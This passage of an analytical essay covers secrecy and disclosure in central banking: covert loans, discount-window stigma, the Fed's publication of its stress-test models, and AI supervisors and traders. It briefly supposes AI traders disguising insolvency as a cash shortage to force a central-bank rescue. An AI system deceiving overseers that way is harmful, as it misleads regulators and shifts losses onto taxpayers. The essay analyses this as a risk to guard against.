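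Secret purchases can have some effect even if nobody learns of them. Naef and Weber (2021), in *How Powerful is Unannounced, Sterilized Foreign Exchange Intervention?*, studied declassified records from the Bretton Woods era, when governments kept exchange rates nearly fixed. The Bank of England did not announce its purchases of pounds or acknowledge them later. Central banks usually buy when their currency is falling, which can make the purchases look useless or harmful. To correct for this, Naef and Weber isolated purchases that reflected how far the pound had been from its target the day before.

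They found that buying pounds worth 1% of the narrow money supply raised the pound by 0.04–0.05%, or a little over a tenth of a cent at the official rate of $2.80 in force until 1967. This suggests that purchases can work without a signal, but the effect is small, and the study has no similar announced purchases to compare it with.

Researchers often have trouble telling which purchases were secret. They usually rely on newspapers, but different newspapers produce different lists, and big traders may know about purchases that journalists miss. Humpage (1999) found no link between news reports and success, and suspected that the labels "secret" and "public" were unreliable.

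Japan's "secret" currency interventions have differed in how long they went unnoticed. Jiji Press described the purchases of 2026 as "stealth" interventions, yet The Straits Times' *Japan intervenes to prop up yen ahead of central bank policy decision* (2026) reported within hours that Japan might have intervened, according to Bessent, and probably had, according to the Nikkei newspaper. In early 2003, Japan intervened on a large scale and the market learned of it only from month-end figures. A study that labelled both episodes secret would treat two different policies as one.

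### Loans that can start a run

When a central bank lends to a struggling bank, secrecy hides both the loan and the bank's need for it. Suppose a bank owes depositors £90 million and has made loans that will eventually repay £100 million. If it has to sell those loans quickly, it gets only 70p in the pound. The £10 million gap between its loans and its deposits can absorb the loss from selling £33 million of loans, which would raise £23 million. The bank can therefore survive sudden withdrawals of £23 million, but not much more.

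The bank could survive withdrawals of £43 million with a £20 million loan from the central bank. But if depositors hear of the loan and conclude that the bank is in trouble, they may withdraw £60 million, leaving it worse off than if it had not borrowed.

Something similar happened to Northern Rock, a British mortgage lender, in September 2007. It depended on borrowing from financial markets, and after that funding largely dried up in August, it asked the Bank of England for emergency support. The BBC reported the request on the evening of 13 September. The next day, customers queued outside the branches and withdrew an estimated £1 billion. They had good reason to, because deposit insurance covered only the first £2,000 in full and 90% of the next £33,000. On 17 September the government promised to guarantee the deposits, and the queues soon disappeared.

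The loan and the guarantee were both public support for Northern Rock, but the loan revealed a problem and left many savers with money at risk, while the guarantee removed their reason to rush to withdraw it. Like the ECB's unlimited offer to buy bonds, the guarantee worked because people knew about it. Keeping the loan secret might have prevented the queues, but it wouldn't have brought back the lenders who had already left. The government nationalised the bank in February 2008.

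Evidence from the Great Depression supports the idea that naming borrowers can cause withdrawals. In *Managing Stigma during a Financial Crisis* (2018), Anbil studied American banks that had borrowed secretly from a government lender. Partial lists of the borrowers then came out unexpectedly, and depositors withdrew more from the listed banks than from the others.

### Britain's covert loans of 2008

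The Bank of England's governor, Mervyn King, told Parliament that he would have preferred to help Northern Rock covertly, but that lawyers thought European rules on market abuse prevented it. A year later, after the American investment bank Lehman Brothers collapsed, the Bank began lending covertly to HBOS on 1 October 2008 and to Royal Bank of Scotland on 7 October. The loans peaked at £61.6 billion, and the banks had repaid everything by mid-January 2009. King revealed the loans on 24 November 2009.

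Depositors did not queue outside either bank as they had at Northern Rock. This is decent evidence that the loans were worth keeping secret, but the government also announced an enormous public rescue of the banking system on 8 October, which may have done more to reassure people.

The secrecy also deprived some investors of information they needed. On 19 November 2008, shareholders of Lloyds TSB voted to buy HBOS without knowing about its emergency loans. HBOS later reported huge losses, and some Lloyds shareholders sued. In *Sharp v Blank* (2019), the High Court found that the directors should have disclosed that HBOS was receiving emergency support. But it dismissed the claim because the shareholders had not shown that the disclosure would have stopped the takeover.

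### Paying to avoid the discount window

The Federal Reserve lends to banks through its discount window. Before the financial crisis it did not publish borrowers' names, but banks still avoided the window because they feared rivals would find out and think them weak. Economists call this discount-window stigma.

The stigma became measurable in December 2007, when the Fed began auctioning loans to banks through the Term Auction Facility, against the same collateral it accepted at the discount window. In *Discount Window Stigma during the 2007–2008 Financial Crisis*, Armantier, Ghysels and colleagues (2015) found that many banks bid more than the window charged, which a bank that cared only about cost had little reason to do. They estimated that banks would pay about 0.44 percentage points extra to avoid the window, and 1.26 points extra after Lehman's collapse. On a 28-day loan of $1 billion,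 these premiums come to about $340,000 and $980,000.

Borrowing carried a stigma even though the Fed kept borrowers' names confidential, partly because people could sometimes work out who had borrowed. The Fed published weekly totals for each of its twelve districts, and a jump in a district with only one or two large banks could point to the borrower. Borrowing at the auctions drew less suspicion because many banks borrowed at the same time, and because a bank in urgent trouble would not have relied on money that arrived a few days after bidding.

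Banks can also provide this cover themselves. In March 2020, eight of the largest American banks announced that they would all borrow from the discount window. As with sunshine trading, the announcement was safe because it revealed nothing bad about any particular bank.

### The Dodd–Frank delay

The Dodd–Frank Act of 2010 requires the Fed to name banks that borrow from the discount window and to publish the amount, the interest rate and information about the collateral, but only after about two years. The deadline is the end of the eighth quarter after the quarter of the loan, so the Fed had until the end of March 2026 to name a bank that borrowed in January 2024.

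The act sets different rules for special crisis programmes. The Fed must report to two congressional committees within seven days of authorising the help, but it doesn't have to publish borrowers' names until a year after the programme ends. It can ask the committees to restrict sensitive details, including names, to their chairs and senior opposition members.

Loans from before the act became public in March 2011, when the Fed released records of its crisis lending after Bloomberg won a freedom-of-information case. Kleymenova (2018), in *Consequences of Mandated Bank Liquidity Disclosures*, found that the release lowered banks' cost of capital, which suggests that investors valued the information. But the banks then held more liquid assets and fewer risky ones, perhaps to avoid needing the discount window again. The delay had protected them from an immediate run, but borrowing still carried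 a stigma.

The Fed waits two years before naming a borrower, but a struggling bank may have to disclose its loans much sooner if investors demand information. In March 2023 First Republic, a Californian bank, disclosed within days that it had borrowed as much as $109 billion from the Fed. It failed on 1 May.

### What overseers could still do

The value of a delayed record depends on which decisions are still open when it comes out.

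| Record | Time since the action | What overseers could still do |
|---|---|---|
| Joint yen purchase | 3 days | Challenge the policy before another purchase |
| Monthly yen total | Up to a month | Question the cost, but not compare each purchase with its effect |
| Daily yen amounts | About 14 weeks | Compare purchases with price movements, and look for suspicious trades |
| Britain's covert loans | Almost 14 months from the first loan | Review the decisions and change the rules for the next crisis |
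| Discount-window loans | About 2 years | Look for favouritism and poor collateral across many loans |

For example, outsiders could identify 3 August as a day worth investigating from the daily figures, but not from the monthly total. They still could not see whether any bank that knew about a purchase in advance had bought yen for itself. A regulator would need the banks' own trading records to check that, and it could ask for them immediately.

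Japan could probably have published the daily amounts sooner. It had finished buying by 3 August, and outsiders already had a rough estimate for the largest purchase. The best argument for waiting is that traders who didn't know when Japan had stopped might have hesitated to bet against the yen. This could justify a few weeks of silence, but it is a weak reason to wait until November. A bank that has received an emergency loan may be vulnerable for much longer, at least until it has repaid the loan and can borrow normally again.

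Confidential access can reduce the drawbacks of delayed disclosure. The central banks in the study by Fratzscher and colleagues let researchers evaluate purchases that the public could not see, but the researchers could not usefully analyse the floating currencies separately, because there were so few that the results might have exposed individual countries' data. A legislator who receives a borrower's name in confidence can question the central bank, but can't ask outside experts whether the answers make sense.

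If an AI agent made emergency loans, its operator could give a supervisor the full log immediately and publish it a fixed time after the borrower repaid. Publication would also need a final deadline, because otherwise the operator could postpone it by renewing the loan. The log should record everyone who learned of the loan before publication, so that the supervisor can check whether they traded on it.

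## The Federal Reserve's stress-test models: from secrecy to publication

The debate over Japan's yen purchases and the Fed's emergency loans was mostly about when to disclose actions. The Fed's stress tests raise the question of whether to disclose rules. For years the Fed withheld many of the equations that help determine how much capital each large American bank must hold, because it feared that banks would learn to game them. In September 2026 it committed to publishing them.

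### From an imaginary recession to a capital requirement

A bank's capital is roughly what it owns minus what it owes, so it is the amount the bank can lose before its creditors lose money. Regulators calculate a bank's capital ratio by dividing its capital by its assets, weighted by risk. A bank with $60 billion of capital and $500 billion of risk-weighted assets has a capital ratio of 12%.

A stress test estimates how far this ratio would fall in a severe recession. The Fed first writes a scenario. In the 2026 scenario, unemployment rises to 10%, house prices fall by 30% and share prices fall by 58%. The Fed then puts the scenario and detailed data from each bank into its models. These are sets of equations that estimate, for example, how much a bank would lose on its mortgages if house prices fell that far.

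Since 2020 the test result has set a requirement called the stress capital buffer. *Proposals to enhance the transparency and public accountability*, a memo by Fed staff (Aiken, Williams and colleagues, 2025), defines it as the drop from the bank's starting ratio to its lowest projected one, plus four quarters of planned dividends. The buffer is never less than 2.5%. Suppose the ratio of the bank above falls from 12% to 9% in the test, and the bank plans dividends worth 0.5%. Its buffer is 3.5%, which is added to a basic minimum of 4.5%, so it needs a ratio of at least 8%. If a slightly different equation had projected a fall to 8%, the bank would need $5 billion more capital.

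The Fed has always published some information about its stress tests. *Preserving the Dynamism and Credibility of Stress Testing* (Barr, 2025) describes the first test, in 2009, when investors didn't know which banks could survive and assumed the worst. The Fed published each bank's result and told 10 of the 19 firms to raise a total of $75 billion. Nine of them raised the money privately within six months. Publishing the results helped restore confidence, although the government had also promised to provide capital if investors would not. The Fed later published its scenarios every year. From 2019 it added some information about its equations and the losses they produced on made-up loan portfolios, but not enough for a bank to calculate its own result.

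### What secrecy deters

Leitner and Williams (2020), in *Model Secrecy and Stress Tests*, asked whether a regulator should show banks its model before they choose their investments. In their setting, the bank knows how a risky asset would perform in a crisis, while the regulator has only a noisy estimate. The bank values the asset more than society does because others bear part of the loss if the bank gets into trouble. If the estimate reaches a pass mark, the bank keeps the asset and gains *u*. If it doesn't, the bank must switch to a safe asset and bears a cost *c*, such as a fall in its share price.

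A bank that can see the estimate buys the asset whenever it will pass, even if the bank knows the estimate is too optimistic. This is gaming and an example of Goodhart's law. A bank that can't see the estimate has to judge its probability of passing, *p*, and buys only if the expected gain from passing, *pu*, is at least the expected loss from failing, (1 − *p*)*c*. Bad assets are less likely to pass, so secrecy deters those first. But a bank that is very afraid of failing will avoid good assets too.

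For example, say that half of the loans a bank could make are good ones, worth 8 to society, and the other half are bad ones that cost society 12. The bank gains 10 from either kind. The regulator's model passes 80% of the good loans and 30% of the bad ones. If the model is public, the bank makes every loan that will pass, and society gains an average of 1.4 per possible loan. If the model is secret, the outcome depends on how much the bank fears failing:

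| Bank's cost of failing | Loans it tries to make under secrecy | Society's gain if secret | Society's gain if public |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Good and bad | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| 20 | Good only | 3.2 | 1.4 |
| 60 | None | 0 | 1.4 |

Publication helps here when the threat is too strong, whereas in the example of the two inspected firms it helped when the threat of a fine was too weak.

The regulator could instead keep the model secret and make the test easier. If 95% of good loans and 70% of bad ones passed, the most cautious bank would make good loans but still avoid bad ones, and society would gain 3.8. Leitner and Williams prove that secrecy is better than full disclosure if the regulator can freely choose the pass mark.

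This result can fail if very different banks have to meet the same pass mark. Suppose there is one cautious bank with a cost of 60 and two bold ones with a cost of 2:

| Policy | Gain from the cautious bank | Gain from each bold bank | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secret model, original test | 0 | 1.4 | 2.8 |
| Secret model, easier test | 3.8 | −0.4 | 3.0 |
| Public model, original test | 1.4 | 1.4 | 4.2 |

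The easier test restores the cautious bank's lending but lets the bold banks make too many bad loans, so publication is best. The Fed is closer to this case than to the one where the regulator can freely choose the pass mark, because it runs the same models and scenario on dozens of banks. But it no longer passes or fails them outright. A bad result now means a larger capital buffer, which probably worries banks less than a public failure would. This weakens the argument that secrecy scares banks away from good loans.

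A regulator can also publish part of what it knows, for instance by telling banks only when its estimate for an asset is very high. Banks would then exploit those estimates, but they would be more careful with other assets because they would infer that the estimates for them were lower. In the published version of the paper, Leitner and Williams (2023) found that some disclosure may be best, for example, if banks have a large appetite for risk. They also warned about the made-up portfolios that the Fed began publishing in 2019. Banks might crowd into loans that resemble those portfolios because they know how the Fed will treat them, and would then all lose money in the same crisis.

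### The lawsuit and the new rules

On 23 December 2024 the Fed announced that it would seek public comment on its models and scenarios. Banks and business groups announced a lawsuit the next day, according to a document from the Senate Banking Committee. The suit concerned the Administrative Procedure Act, which generally requires American agencies to publish proposed rules and consider comments on them. SIFMA (2026), which represents securities firms, calls public feedback on the tests critical to meeting the Fed's obligations under the act. In May 2025 the two sides paused the case after the Fed promised to disclose its models, according to Risk.net's *Fed agrees to unveil stress-test models in transparency U-turn*.

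The proposal followed on 24 October 2025. The Fed published the equations, variables and coefficients of each model, along with its assumptions, its limitations and the alternatives that staff had considered. It also promised to seek comment before making any material change, which Sullivan & Cromwell (2025), a law firm, describes as one that moves any bank's projected ratio by at least 0.20 percentage points or the average by at least 0.10. The proposed calendar for each test was:

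| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 30 September of the year before | Date of the balance sheets that the Fed tests |
| 15 October | Fed proposes the scenario and takes comments for at least 30 days |
| 15 February | Fed publishes the final scenario |
| 15 May | Fed publishes full documentation of the models |
| June | Fed publishes the results |

The balance sheets previously dated from 31 December. The Fed moved the date to allow time for comments on the scenario, but the change also limits gaming, because the scenario now comes out two weeks after the Fed has recorded a bank's assets, too late for the bank to rearrange them. The protection is only partial, because banks will already know most of the equations from the year before. They may also be able to work out much of the scenario in advance, because the Fed proposed to publish guides for setting nine of its variables, up from two.

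The Fed adopted the final rules on 30 September 2026 by six votes to one (Campbell, 2026, *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*). The rules largely follow the proposals, according to a Chinese news report, 鲍's *美联储6比1投票通过压力测试改革*. From 2028 the Fed will also base each buffer on the average of two years' results, and it expects the changes to roughly halve the volatility of capital requirements. For banks with large trading businesses, it will run two sudden market shocks each year and count the larger loss. That should make it harder for a bank to pass by protecting itself against a single shock.

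### Barr's case against publication

Michael Barr, who led the Fed's bank supervision before Michelle Bowman, cast the only vote against both the proposal and the final rules. He compares full transparency to "handing out the questions to the test in advance".

*Statement on Proposals to Enhance the Transparency and Public Accountability* (Barr, 2025), a dissent from the proposal, argues that banks will move into assets whose risks the models underestimate. The proposed mortgage model may create such an opening because it drops regional differences in losses. Suppose it projects crisis losses of 4% on a certain type of mortgage everywhere, while a bank expects 3% in one city and 7% in another, where borrowers pay more interest. If the bank moved $10 billion of lending from the first city to the second, it would add $400 million to the losses it expects in a crisis and nothing to its losses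 in the test. If many banks did the same, they would all be exposed to that city. Barr also expects banks to neglect their own risk models and rely on the Fed's, which would leave fewer people looking for dangers that the Fed has missed.

Barr's second worry is that the stress test will become rigid. The test for Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two giant mortgage companies, had become formulaic before the 2008 crisis and failed to capture their growing risks. Barr saw the same problem from February 2026, when the Fed froze banks' buffers until 2027 so that it could first consider comments on the models. In *Statements on Stress Test Capital Buffer Extension and Final 2026 Stress Test* (Barr, 2026), he objected that the frozen buffers were out of date. Banks' loans had grown by around 10% in 2025, mostly in credit cards and lending to businesses. A buffer is a percentage of risk-weighted assets,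 so it still grows in dollars when a bank lends more, but a frozen percentage can't reflect a shift towards loans that do worse in a recession. The freeze is decent evidence that consultation causes delay, though the delay may be a one-off result of publishing everything for the first time. The Fed can also make small model changes without asking for comments first.

Barr's third argument is that banks will end up with less capital. He calculated that three of the proposed models would have raised projected capital ratios by about one percentage point in the 2024 or 2025 test, which is worth about $115 billion. This figure measures the effect of changing the models, which the Fed could have done in secret. Fed staff also expected changes to the bank revenue model to offset most of the increase. Barr doubted that the offset would last, because the revenue model would rely on banks' own estimates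 and give them a reason to be optimistic.

Barr argues that during the comment process a bank will report an error that costs it $2 billion but keep quiet about one in its favour. If the Fed corrects only the errors it hears about, requirements will drift downwards even if every correction is right. He adds that the Fed can't make the details secret again if publication turns out badly, at least until the models have changed a great deal.

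Barr would prefer to stop using the test to set capital requirements and to raise fixed requirements to compensate. He argues that this would remove the legal case for publishing the models, so the Fed could keep them secret and change them quickly. But he admits that a fixed requirement would fit each bank's risks less closely. He would let the Fed impose individual requirements in exceptional cases, which would bring back some of the discretion that banks complained about.

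### Bowman's case for publication

Bowman argues mainly on due-process grounds that a bank whose capital requirement rises by billions of dollars should be able to find out why and contest the increase. The ABA Banking Journal (2025) reports her complaint that the Fed disclosed too little about the programme, that its results swung too much from year to year, and that it lacked "any meaningful appeals process". Her argument doesn't depend on whether publication makes the test better at measuring risk, and it would justify accepting some gaming in exchange for fair treatment.

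She also argues that publication will make the models more accurate because the Fed can use public feedback to correct their deficiencies, according to Bloomberg's *Fed Unveils Stress Test Criteria as Agency Overhauls Exams* (2026). Kupiec similarly argues in *A regulatory stress test to-do list* that outsiders can't verify a model they can't see, and that an inaccurate model can misdirect a lot of lending. Aiken and colleagues hope for comments from academics and financial analysts as well as banks. Academics and analysts could report errors that banks prefer to leave uncorrected, but they have much less money at stake and can't see the banks' confidential data.

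The third part of her case is accountability. If the models are public, people outside the Fed can judge whether it is being too harsh or too lenient. Investors can also use the models to assess a bank's risks, so publication could add to the pressure on a reckless bank.

An appeal by Morgan Stanley gives some support to both governors. In September 2025 the Fed agreed to recalculate the bank's buffer. The Federal Reserve (2026) then made two corresponding changes for all banks in that year's test. One lowered the assumed losses on certain loans to fit the historical record, and the other excluded more highly rated governments from the list of trading partners that might default. Bowman could point out that a bank had found assumptions that needed correcting, and Barr could reply that the bank had asked only for corrections that helped it. The case shows that appeals could succeed before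 the new rules, though few banks would have known enough about the models to make a strong case.

### Do banks game the models they know?

Barr's best example is from the late 2010s, when some banks bought "macro hedges", contracts that would pay out in a deep recession like the one in the test. The contracts were cheap because investors thought such a recession very unlikely. They were also short-term, so a bank would have had to keep renewing them at rapidly rising prices as a real recession approached. The hedges cut some banks' projected losses by billions of dollars without providing much real protection. Supervisors eventually dealt with the practice.

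This is good evidence that banks respond to what they know about the test. But they did this while the models were still largely secret, because they needed only a rough idea of the scenario, so the episode doesn't show how much more gaming publishing the equations will allow. Barr complains that the Fed acknowledged in its proposal that gaming would increase but didn't try to estimate the effect on capital.

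Evidence on the harm from secrecy is also indirect. Leitner and Williams cite a 2016 study by Gissler, Oldfather and Ruffino suggesting that banks cut mortgage lending when they were uncertain about new mortgage rules. Uncertainty about a stress-test model might have a similar effect, but a bank can postpone a loan until a pending rule is final, and waiting doesn't help if the model is permanently secret.

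The 2026 test provides little evidence about gaming, even though the Fed had published its proposed models eight months before the results. Those models were still out for comment, so the Fed ran the test on models largely unchanged from 2025 (Federal Reserve, 2026). The results also had no effect on capital requirements. Banks had about two months between the proposal and the end of 2025, when the Fed recorded their balance sheets, and they could not yet have known that the results wouldn't affect their capital requirements. But any bank that prepared for the proposed models was preparing for models the test didn't use.

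All 32 banks stayed above their minimum ratios. Their combined ratio fell from 12.8% to 11.2%, a smaller drop than in recent years. The Fed attributes the smaller drop mainly to higher interest income, which more than offset larger loan losses and smaller gains on bonds. Ten more banks took part than in 2025, which makes the totals harder to compare. Large banks then paid record sums to their shareholders, 鲍 reports. The test had left the banks' requirements unchanged, so those payments are not evidence about the effects of publication.

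The 2027 test should be more informative. Researchers could look for banks that moved into assets with low projected losses after October 2025, and check whether those assets paid unusually high interest, which would suggest that investors thought them riskier than the Fed did. Smaller banks outside the test would be a useful comparison, because its coefficients give them no reason to change their holdings.

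### Publishing an AI supervisor's rule

Suppose an online marketplace uses an AI agent that gives each seller who applies a risk score and rejects those who score above a limit. Sellers know more about their own honesty than the agent does, they can change what it measures, and rejection costs them money, so the trade-off in Leitner and Williams' model applies. If the operator publishes the scoring rule, honest sellers will no longer stay away for fear of an unexplained rejection, but dishonest ones will know how to pass.

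Secrecy is harder to maintain for an agent that makes thousands of decisions a day than for the Federal Reserve, which gives each bank a result at most once a year. A dishonest seller could send the agent a hundred slightly different applications and work out the rule from the answers, much as traders worked out the Bank of Canada's formula. The operator would have to limit repeat applications or accept that the rule would be secret only from honest sellers who apply once.

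The Fed's models are also easier for outsiders to critique than many AI models. An economist can read a coefficient, see how much a fall in house prices adds to mortgage losses, and argue that the figure is too low. The billions of numbers inside a large AI model mean little to a reader, but anyone who has them can run a copy and try out applications in private until one passes. Publishing them would help people game the agent far more than it would help them hold the operator accountable. The operator could instead publish the factors the agent is supposed to consider and how often it wrongly rejects honest sellers, and give an auditor access to the model.

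Barr's concern about rigidity carries over less well, because the rigidity comes mainly from the American law on consultation. A private operator could publish a new rule on the day it takes effect. An AI agent could also set a different pass mark for each seller, which Leitner and Williams' results suggest would strengthen the case for secrecy. But a seller held to a stricter standard than its competitors, and unable to see either standard, would have much the same complaint as the banks that sued the Fed.

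## Central banks and AI traders: secrecy, simple rules and randomness

A central bank could hand supervision to an AI agent, and the banks and traders it supervises could use AI to study the agent's behavior. Economists who have thought about this expect vagueness to protect central banks less than it does today, but they disagree about what should replace it.

### BoB, the Bank of England Bot

*Artificial intelligence as a central banker*, a VoxEU column by Jon Danielsson, Robert Macrae and Andreas Uthemann, describes a hypothetical future AI supervisor called BoB, the Bank of England Bot. BoB gathers data, looks for dangerous risks and advises officials in a crisis. Its designers have to give it fixed objectives, which it pursues consistently. This makes it predictable, and a bank that deals with it often enough can work out its objectives from its decisions.

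Suppose BoB investigates any bank that puts more than a certain share of its assets into a risky bond. The limit is secret, but banks know it is somewhere between 0% and 16%. A bank that tries 8% learns from BoB's reaction which half of the range contains the limit, and each further test halves the remaining range. After six tests the bank knows the limit to within a quarter of a percentage point. It can then stay just below the limit, or look for a similar bond that BoB doesn't count. BoB is at a disadvantage because it has to watch the whole financial system and an opponent needs only one loophole.

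Human supervisors are harder to predict because they interpret rules differently from one another and change their minds. If one inspector objects at 7% and another at 10%, the bank's tests give conflicting results. Daníelsson, Macrae and Uthemann (2022), in *Artificial intelligence and systemic risk*, add that authorities often practise constructive ambiguity, meaning they are deliberately vague about whether or how they will act. A bank that can't count on a rescue has more reason to be careful. Daníelsson and colleagues argue that an AI with fixed objectives can't be ambiguous in this way, and that its visible trigger points could help traders coordinate, for example to withdraw their money all at once.

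The argument is weaker for today's language-model agents, because an operator can give them instructions as vague as "protect depositors without encouraging recklessness". But an agent with vague instructions may still behave predictably, and if the same agent supervises every bank, the banks can pool what they learn about it.

The standard defence is to make some of BoB's responses random. VoxEU gives two reasons to doubt that this would work. The first is that supervision has to be transparent and fair, so programmed randomness would be unacceptable except in special cases. The second is that firms could learn the probabilities by watching repeated decisions. This second objection seems wrong, or at least too strong, because learning the odds helps a firm cheat only when the odds are too lenient. In the example of the two inspected firms, the coin toss deterred both even though they knew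 the odds.

### Rescues with a published trigger

Danielsson and Uthemann later came to see some advantages in being predictable. In *Artificial intelligence and financial crises* (2024), they advise authorities to build their own AI systems, connect them directly to those of private firms, and set up emergency facilities with rules fixed in advance.

The authority's AI could ask a bank's AI over a direct link what it would do if the bank lost, say, a tenth of its deposits. Banks would be tempted to claim that disaster will follow unless the authority steps in, as they already do in almost every crisis. The authority could ask several banks the same question, or word it in several ways, to see whose answers are inconsistent.

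The main argument for fixed rules is speed. If AI traders all decide to sell, a crisis that used to take days or weeks could be over in minutes or hours, before a committee can meet. A central bank could instead promise to step in automatically once prices fall by a set amount. Traders would then have no reason to join a strategy that pays only if prices fall further. The European Central Bank's offer to buy unlimited amounts of bonds calmed investors in a similar way, although the bank kept secret the exact yield at which it would buy.

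A known floor under prices also encourages reckless borrowing. If the central bank promises to buy a bond at 10% below today's price, a fund with £10 million of its own can borrow £90 million and buy £100 million of the bond. Its lenders can't lose, so they have no reason to charge for the risk. Danielsson and Uthemann (2025), in *How central banks can meet the financial stability challenges*, suggest lending against collateral on terms set in advance, including a haircut, which makes the loan smaller than the collateral's value. They also want supervisors to track which AI systems banks use to manage their cash, since banks with similar systems may all pull their money out at the same moment.

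### Asymmetric understanding

In *Artificial Intelligence and the Brave New World in Finance*, a paper for the Kansas City Fed's annual conference at Jackson Hole, Brunnermeier (2026) is more pessimistic about what an authority can know. He starts from the familiar problem of asymmetric information. The seller of a used car may know that the engine is failing when the buyer doesn't, but both know what a failing engine is.

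Brunnermeier defines understanding relative to a question. Someone understands a question if adding more correct detail to their picture of the world would not change the answer it gives. Understanding is asymmetric when one side can reliably work out how the other will respond, while the other side's best account of the first is systematically wrong.

The main illustration comes from the board game Go. In 2016, the program AlphaGo was playing the champion Lee Sedol when it made move 37 of their second game. Professional commentators first took the move for a mistake, and the asymmetry ended when they later worked out its logic. The definition also requires the program to understand its opponent, so a program that is merely erratic doesn't fit.

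Brunnermeier argues that central banks are at a disadvantage because AI models can train on their speeches, minutes and past decisions, while the banks can't read the models. He says this would be true even if central banks used AI themselves. In the official response at the conference, *Discussion of Brunnermeier's "Artificial Intelligence and the Brave New World in Finance"*, Rajan asks whether the contest is really humans against AI or humans with AI on both sides. Central banks can also demand confidential data, which traders can't. If a central bank could question private AI systems directly, as Danielsson and Uthemann propose, it might learn to predict them without being able to explain them.

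Brunnermeier presents this as an adverse scenario to prepare for, and thinks AI's benefits to finance will probably outweigh the dangers. He doesn't measure the gap in understanding, leaving that to future research. Saphir reported that central bankers at Jackson Hole were more concerned with immediate problems, although Susan Collins, the head of the Boston Fed, said that papers that "help frame stark alternatives" could lead to a robust conversation.

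### How traders could force a rescue

Brunnermeier worries most about financial dominance, where a central bank has to cut interest rates or lend because refusing would set off a crisis. A central bank can contribute to this by being predictable. When traders know how the bank will react, markets look safer and traders borrow more. Their debts make any fall in prices more damaging, which makes it harder for the bank to refuse help. AI traders might engineer such a situation, for instance by making insolvency look like a temporary shortage of cash, and the bank might realize this only afterwards.

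Suppose a group of funds can take a gamble with an 80% chance of gaining £10 billion and a 20% chance of losing £50 billion. On average it loses £2 billion, so the funds should not take it. If the central bank is certain to cover the loss, the gamble earns them £8 billion on average. They break even when the chance of a rescue is 20%, so a central bank can deter them by being vague about whether it would rescue them, as long as they think the chance is lower than that.

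Suppose a rescue would cost taxpayers £50 billion and a collapse would cost the economy £200 billion. A central bank that weighs these costs will always choose the rescue, whatever it has hinted beforehand. Brunnermeier expects AI to detect such patterns in a central bank's behaviour even if the bank never announces them. Secrecy would still hide the rule from ordinary investors, who would see only arbitrary decisions and are the least able to exploit the rule.

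He therefore concludes that constructive ambiguity will end. Because a bank can't hide a pattern in its interventions, the only ambiguity he considers robust is genuine randomisation within announced bounds. For example, a central bank could say that it will support the bond market after a fall of between 8% and 12%, and draw a new trigger at random each time. If the trigger were secret but fixed at 10%, traders could estimate it after its first use. Currency traders worked out the Bank of Canada's hidden formula from its purchases decades ago, without AI.

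### Can AI predict the Fed?

Brunnermeier cites *FOMC In Silico* (Kazinnik and Sinclair, 2025), an attempt to simulate the committee that sets American interest rates. The paper first simulated a single meeting, in July 2025. The artificial committee chose a rate of 4.42%, inside the existing range of 4.25–4.50%.

For a new version in July 2026, Kazinnik and Sinclair simulated 218 Fed meetings going back to 2000. They had the language model GPT-4o play each member, using the member's biography, economic data available at the time and the Fed's previous statement. The members discussed the economy and then interest rates before voting. The table compares the results with simpler forecasts, including the Taylor rule, a formula that sets the rate from inflation and the state of the economy. Errors are in percentage points.

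| Forecast | Average error | Rise, cut or no change correct | Average error when the Fed moved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated committee | 0.083 | 90.8% | 0.128 |
| Same members' opinions, combined by a formula | 0.075 | 93.1% | 0.136 |
| No change every time | 0.126 | 66.1% | 0.370 |
| Taylor rule | 0.396 | 28.4% | 0.350 |

The model may have remembered the Fed's decisions, since it could state them for 97.2% of the meetings without any economic data. Kazinnik and Sinclair reply that the average error was almost the same before and after October 2023, when the model's training data ended. But from late 2023 to June 2026, the system did only about as well as a forecast of no change at every meeting. It got the direction right at 18 of 23 meetings, while the no-change forecast would have been right at 17, with a slightly smaller average error. The Fed cut its rate at the other six, by 1.75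 points in total.

The system made its biggest errors when the Fed did something unusual. In March 2020 the Fed cut its rate by a full point at an emergency meeting, and the simulated rate was 0.655 points too high. In 2022 the system kept predicting smaller increases than the Fed made. A trader who wants to force a rescue has to predict emergencies, and has few past ones to learn from. *On the use of artificial intelligence in financial regulations* (Danielsson and Uthemann, 2023) cites a database in which the typical OECD country has a systemic crisis once every 43 years.

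Ambiguity may therefore last longer in emergency lending than in routine supervision, where a bank can test BoB every week. But traders don't need much data to guess that a central bank will prefer a £50 billion rescue to a £200 billion collapse, so ambiguity about the largest rescues was probably already weak before AI.

Another system did better on a smaller sample. Hou, Rao and colleagues (2025), in *FedSight AI*, report 93.75% accuracy for meetings in 2023 and 2024, equivalent to one mistake in the 16 scheduled meetings of those years. Current models are much more capable than GPT-4o, so they may well predict the Fed better. But Brunnermeier's argument depends on whether they predict it better than existing traders do, and Kazinnik and Sinclair don't compare their forecasts with interest-rate futures, whose prices already reflect what traders expect.

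The simulations also cast some doubt on how much protection human variety provides. In a scenario with rising prices and a weak economy, Kazinnik and Sinclair replaced four of the twelve members, once with historical policymakers who favoured higher rates and once with historical policymakers who favoured lower rates. The two committees ended the year 1.68 points apart. People do differ, but an AI can read each member's speeches and voting record and predict them separately.

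The Fed stopped giving forward guidance in June 2026, which makes a better test possible. If AI forecasts the Fed's decisions after that date as accurately as it forecast earlier ones, the Fed is hiding little from AI by withholding guidance.

### Blunt rules

Brunnermeier recommends that authorities replace finely tuned rules with simple, strict ones. A rule with many categories gives an opponent more places to look for gaps. Published stress-test models carry the same risk. Suppose a bank needs £2 of capital for every £100 of safe loans and £8 for every £100 of risky ones. The bank gains by finding risky loans that count as safe. If it needs £5 for either kind, it gains nothing from relabelling loans, but it now has a reason to prefer risky ones, which pay more interest. Brunnermeier acknowledges this drawback and calls blunt rules "a retreat".

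Blunt rules don't close every gap either. The leverage ratio, which limits how much a bank can borrow relative to its capital, is one of the bluntest banking rules. Danielsson and Uthemann (2025) point out that AI could help a bank get around it, perhaps with derivatives that have the same effect as borrowing but are counted differently. Rajan notes that regulators already have tools for dealing with people and firms they don't understand, such as capital and collateral requirements and limits on size and borrowing. He concludes that policy changes "require more experience and debate".

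### Collusion and coarser data

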